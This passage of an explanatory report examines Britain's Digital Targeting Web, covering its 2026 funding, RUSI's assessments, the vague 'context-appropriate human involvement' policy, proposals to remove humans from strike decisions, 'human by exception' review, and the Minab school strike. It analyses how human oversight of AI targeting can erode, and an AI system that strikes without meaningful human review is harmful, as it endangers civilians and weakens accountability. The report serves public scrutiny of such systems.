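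On 20 July Healey became Chancellor under a new prime minister, taking charge of the department he had accused of being unwilling to pay. In his first Budget, on 28 October, he had to deal with a £4.7 billion gap in the plan's funding, more than twice the web's whole allocation. He said that "reprioritization" in other departments would fill it, according to the Reuters report in Defense News, *UK's Healey says government will fill defense plan gap by 'reprioritizing'* (2026). This protected a plan of about the size he had resigned over.

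He also aimed to spend 3 per cent of GDP on defence by 2030, but left how to get there to a spending review in 2027, as MercoPress' *UK Government aims to spend 3% of GDP on defense by 2030* (2026) reported. This was firmer than the investment plan, which had promised 3 per cent only at some point in the next Parliament, which could run until 2034. Tan Dhesi, who chairs the Commons Defence Committee, was pleased that the plan now had full funding, but complained in the Defence Committee's *Budget* (2026) that Healey had put off key decisions. Healey also set up a defence financing taskforce to attract private money, according to Lyon's *Budget 2026* (2026) in the newspaper City AM.

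Healey attributed his caution to the state of the public finances. "Fiscal discipline is my first commitment as Chancellor," he told MPs in his *Budget 2026 speech* (2026). He said official forecasters expected the government to spend £14 billion more on debt interest that year, largely because of the war in the Middle East. That is nearly as much as the investment plan adds to defence over four years. It is a reasonable constraint for a Chancellor to cite, but much of it already applied in June, when he was on the other side of the argument.

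### RUSI's second assessment

A week after the Budget, Sylvia's paper for RUSI was more favourable about the web than the 2025 assessment had been. Sylvia found that the web had "progressed significantly", both as an idea and in the technical work of connecting systems.

Sylvia also explained that the web has no end state because officials never meant it to produce a single product. Sylvia considered joining up the ministry's computer systems arguably as important as faster targeting. The ministry could join up its systems and still not strike targets any faster, so the two aims need separate measures.

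Most of the gaps Sylvia identified are in the organisation rather than the technology. The web's leaders need more authority over other people's budgets. The bodies that design, check and operate it are short of digital skills. Companies need clearer signals about what the ministry will buy. Too much of the cooperation between the web's teams, the services and industry depends on people who happen to know each other. Security checks need to be fast enough for frequent software updates. Several of these problems, including weak authority and uncertain funding, were already in the 2025 assessment, so the engineers seem to have moved faster than the institution.

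Outsiders may learn more in 2027 from the ministry's first annual report on the investment plan, due by July, and from Steadfast Defender, NATO's largest multinational exercise. A 2025 RUSI paper predicted that the exercise would decide whether the web counted as a success. It would test the connections between services and countries that Asgard has mostly left untested, and outsiders could learn from the results if the ministry this time publishes how long each step took and how many targets the system got wrong.

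## Would a person or a machine decide to strike?

Officially, a person would decide. POST describes the web as decision support for human operators, and since 2022 Ministry of Defence policy has required people to play some part in any weapon that finds and attacks targets. Officials have never specified how large that part should be. In 2026 a defence minister and the team building the web both described the human role in terms that could make it quite small.

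### What the policy rules out

The Ministry of Defence set out the policy in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that can find, choose and attack its own targets. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, the government told the United Nations in 2024 that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them", and that no state should develop or deploy them. The government defined these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability.

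The definition is nearly circular. A weapon counts as fully autonomous if it lacks the human involvement appropriate to its context, and the ministry judges what is appropriate. Suppose officials decided that, against a swarm of drones, an officer need only switch on a gun and limit where and for how long it could fire. The gun could then pick its own targets within those limits without being fully autonomous in the government's sense, since the officer would still be accountable for it.

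In *Killing By Code*, the campaign group Drone Wars UK calls the wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That is a bit harsh, because a ship's defences and an air strike on a town call for different kinds of control. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a ministry-sponsored research paper, likewise says that the nature of human involvement, and the reason for it, vary with the system and its use. But a flexible rule needs worked examples. When a peer asked in 2022 how officers would know which weapons and practices were acceptable, Baroness Goldie replied for the government that officials were "currently exploring processes" (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022).

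The policy also leaves a gap, because it covers weapons and the web is not a weapon. RUSI gives the example of a drone that investigates a target detected by a satellite and instantly sends the coordinates to an artillery unit, with no human involvement in the kill chain. Neither the drone nor the gun would have to be an autonomous weapon by itself. Soldiers might still load and fire the gun, but they would be firing at coordinates they could not check.

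### Approval, veto or neither

People can be involved in a strike in very different ways:

- **A person approves each strike** ("in the loop"). No weapon fires until someone says yes.
- **A person supervises and can veto** ("on the loop"). The system attacks unless someone stops it.
- **No person takes part in the individual strike** ("out of the loop"). People choose the weapon, the area and the kinds of target beforehand, and the system does the rest.

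If the person does nothing, a system that needs approval does not fire, while a system that allows a veto carries on. This difference matters a great deal for the web because officials expect an enemy to jam it, and a headquarters that loses its radio link can neither approve nor veto a strike.

British forces have long accepted a good deal of automation in air defence. Tom Watts's evidence to Parliament, *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, cites Phalanx, a short-range gun that protects ships against missiles, as one of the systems that have defended British forces within set limits for decades. A missile flying at about the speed of sound covers 20 kilometres in a minute, so a crew that had to discuss every shot could lose the ship.

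Approval can also involve more or less scrutiny. A commander who studies the images for an hour and one who taps "accept" after four seconds have both approved the strike. Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* argues that speeding up decisions reduces people to "merely rubber-stamping the output of the machine". So calling software "decision support" isn't very informative. In January 2026 the ministry gave 26 companies Army contracts for what it called "advanced digital decision-supporting capabilities". Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* described the same contracts as being for "autonomous targeting systems". Either description could be accurate, depending on how much time and information the person approving a strike has.

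### Carns and the loop

In his 2025 statements on the web, Healey did not describe a machine making any decisions. Al Carns, who served under him as armed forces minister, went further in late May 2026. After a drone industry summit in Riga, Carns told the Financial Times that there must always be a human in the loop, but that Britain also had to be able to remove that person "when required", because its enemies would not worry about keeping one there. He added that some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

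Carns insisted that this was consistent with government policy. He is probably right, because the ministry could decide that in some contexts appropriate human involvement ends before the weapon picks its target. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that no British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions. But she said removing them could put "significant pressure" on the legal rules about responsibility and protecting civilians.

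The Financial Times reported that some officials also wanted human involvement to be optional, and that in February the government had begun reviewing the rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems. A senior British military official had warned in a lecture the previous December that machines were "already hunting humans on the battlefield in Ukraine".

The argument from adversaries is weaker than it sounds. If Russia removes people from its decisions, its forces may strike faster, but they may also waste more ammunition and be easier to fool. Three weeks before Carns spoke during a visit to Latvia, two Ukrainian drones accidentally hit an oil facility there. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. One theory in the Latvian military was that the drones were heading for a Russian oil site and locked on to the wrong one by themselves. Enemy deception is a military reason to keep people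 involved, in addition to the ethical ones. RUSI makes the same point about false radio and radar signals, which could lead forces to fire at targets that don't exist.

The better argument is about time. It is strongest for incoming missiles, where delay could be fatal and few civilian objects look like the target. It is weakest for a headquarters in a town, which will probably still be there in an hour and may have families next door. Enemy artillery shelling British troops falls in between, because every minute of checking could mean more soldiers killed, but the guns may be parked beside a farmhouse. Carns spoke only of when it was "required", and that could reasonably differ between these cases.

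### "Human by exception"

In March 2026 the team behind the web presented its principles to companies at an industry day. One of the two that RUSI quotes from the slides is "automation by default, human by exception". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on the slides on 13 November, and a second-hand account of its story has "autonomous" instead of "automation". The difference matters because an automated tool, such as a spreadsheet, isn't necessarily autonomous.

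Neither version makes clear what would be automatic. The principle could apply only to handling data, such as moving files between networks or deciding who may open them, which few people would object to. It could also apply to the decision to fire. A third possibility, which seems at least as likely as either, is that it applies to the checks in between, where staff confirm that the software has identified a target correctly.

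For those checks, "by exception" would normally mean that a person sees only the cases the software flags as doubtful. This works when the software rates its wrong matches as doubtful. If it matches a target to an out-of-date record with high confidence, it does not flag the match, and the mistake goes through with the routine cases.

The Challenge Book, which the Ministry of Defence published the same month, is only partly reassuring. One of its guiding principles is "Assume automation; prove trust", with rules written into the software. It also requires that AI stay within the legal framework for targeting, and that humans "remain in the loop, augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, the last requirement means that humans don't take the decisions. Officials almost certainly meant that AI would support human decisions, because elsewhere in the document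 people authorise courses of action.

General Barrons, one of the reviewers who proposed the web, told MPs in July that "clever people" would supervise the AI, according to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. He also said that the purpose was to support decision-making, including ranking targets and allocating them to weapons. According to RUSI, practitioners often lack a shared understanding of how the web will change their jobs, including how much of the work it will automate.

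### Too many targets to check

The slides also included a goal for the number of targets in a given time, which RUSI prints as "XX targets in XX time". A calculation with invented figures shows how a large number of targets puts pressure on human review.

If a proper check takes 20 minutes, checking 300 targets a week takes 100 hours, which three people could just about manage. Checking 2,000 moving targets a week takes about 667 hours, and an army could probably find the 17 people needed. The real obstacle is timing. A missile launcher that will drive away in five minutes will be gone before anyone can finish a 20-minute check, and adding staff doesn't change that. Targets also come in bursts. If 100 appear in the first hour of an attack, they need about 33 hours of checking almost at once.

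RUSI mentions a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. Checking each one for 20 minutes would take 1,000 hours a day.

Commanders in this position can shorten the check, let some targets go, approve whole categories of target in advance, or spread the decisions among more people. RUSI expects the last of these. It argues that in a war with hundreds of strikes a day, ministers and senior officers could not stay involved in each one as they did in counter-terrorism campaigns, so mid-level or even junior commanders would have to decide most strikes. A person would still be in charge, but a more junior one who may have less time and advice. RUSI acknowledges that some of these commanders will cause significant civilian harm, and that ministers will bear the political consequences of decisions they didn't make. An official told its researchers that the results of strikes now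 appear instantly on social media, so ministers may become less willing to delegate just when they need to delegate more.

The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to make sure that a target is military, and never to make civilians the target. In *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*, published by Queen Mary University of London in June 2025, the political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that this takes human judgement about context and intent, and that a targeting web could leave soldiers minutes or seconds for it. She cites an estimate that Maven, the American targeting software that NATO has also bought, could let a small team make 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If ten people shared those decisions, each would have 36 seconds per decision.

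Schwarz also warns of a "flash war", in which a false alarm leads to a real attack before anyone has checked the alarm. Her example is a system that mistakes a school bus near a border for a hostile tank. The risk seems greatest in a crisis before war, when waiting ten minutes would often do little harm and a mistaken shot could start the fighting.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, an American missile strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed at least 157 people, most of them children. Drone Wars UK draws on a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry spoke anonymously. The school had once been part of a neighbouring naval site, but a wall had separated the two for at least nine years, and satellite images showed the school's painted walls and sports facilities.

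The officials told Bloomberg that staff had reassessed and approved more than 1,000 potential targets within days, work that had taken weeks or months before earlier conflicts. Some personnel expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, and some relied too much on its AI.

Human approval of the kind British policy seems to promise did not prevent this. Some of the people in the loop believed the software was doing a check that it wasn't doing. A rule of "human by exception" carries the same danger.

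It is much harder to say how much of the blame belongs to AI, because, as RUSI notes, others have attributed the strike to human error, and the Pentagon had cut its offices for protecting civilians. Strikes planned from paper files have also hit the wrong building. Software could help prevent such mistakes. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A program could also compare all 1,000 targets with recent images, which tired staff could not.

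But better software might not mean fewer deaths. Drone Wars UK points out that with 1,000 targets a day, a 1% failure rate could mean ten incidents of civilian harm daily. The 1% is an assumption, but the same reasoning applies at other rates. A force that halves its error rate but strikes four times as often makes twice as many mistakes.

Iain Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, a force cannot know its error rate. Overton, who works for the research and campaign group Action on Armed Violence, had objected to the web from the start. He told the Morning Star, in *MoD's £1bn AI spend could make violence ‘more opaque, less accountable’* (2025), that such systems "collapse the gap between surveillance and strike" and erase lines of accountability. His complaint about records is more useful because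 the ministry could act on it without giving up the web. Officials will also need the records if they want to argue that AI makes strikes more precise.

### Can safeguards make targeting faster?

The other principle RUSI quotes from the slides is that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". RUSI's researchers reply that this "fundamentally misunderstands the purpose of safeguards". They argue that a legal review is an extra step, so it cannot speed up targeting, just as friction cannot speed up a moving object. Their paper received funding from four technology and defence companies, including Thales and Leonardo, so it is hard to dismiss as hostile to the industry.

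A more charitable reading is that work done in advance can save time later. If lawyers have already listed the hospitals that no one may strike, an officer doesn't need to ring the lawyers about each one. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record members arguing in December 2025 that ethics could be "an enabler", because clear boundaries let people decide with confidence.

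RUSI's argument is still stronger, because of the word "must". Some checks can't be done in advance, such as whether a bus has just stopped beside the launcher. A check fails by the slides' standard if it makes an officer wait, even though that may be its purpose. Several practitioners told RUSI they doubted that such rigorous safeguards were needed at all, since Britain's enemies don't feel bound by them. If that view is common in the forces, a principle that treats delay as a fault will strengthen it.

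### Who checks the ministry

The ethics panel was the Ministry of Defence's main source of outside advice on these questions. The ministry set it up in 2021 with experts from universities, industry and civil society, and gave it no power to make decisions. Its members included Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns to reduce the harm weapons cause.

The panel's eleventh and last known meeting was on 3 December 2025. It had not met since February, and in that time the ministry had announced the Digital Targeting Web, published the defence review and taken Asgard to Estonia. Members asked to meet more often, and officials agreed to draw up a schedule.

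Much of the discussion that day was about systems like the web. Alex Blanchard of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, told the panel that a wrong output from decision support software does harm only if a person believes and acts on it. The main protection is therefore users' ability to challenge, correct or ignore the output. Panel members wanted the ministry to build in ways for people to disagree with it. They also warned that software used long before a strike can have an "invisible" influence on it. A commander may carefully review ten targets and never learn which others the software left off the list, or why.

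Drone Wars UK reports that by the autumn of 2026 the ministry had replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group. It commented that the ministry apparently preferred experts to ethics, though the old panel also consisted of experts. It matters more whether the new group includes critics such as Moyes, publishes its minutes and sees plans before ministers approve them. The ministry has meanwhile given £100 million to a taskforce for adopting AI quickly, and exempted it from some of the usual financial and procedural controls.

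International rules are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Governments that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms, were due to hold a review meeting in Geneva in November 2026, which campaigners hoped would lead to a treaty on autonomous weapons. Drone Wars UK cites reports that the larger military powers weakened the draft text and removed key elements at the final preparatory session. Even a ban in the terms Britain gave the UN in 2024 would constrain the Digital Targeting Web very little, because each government could still decide how much human involvement was appropriate.
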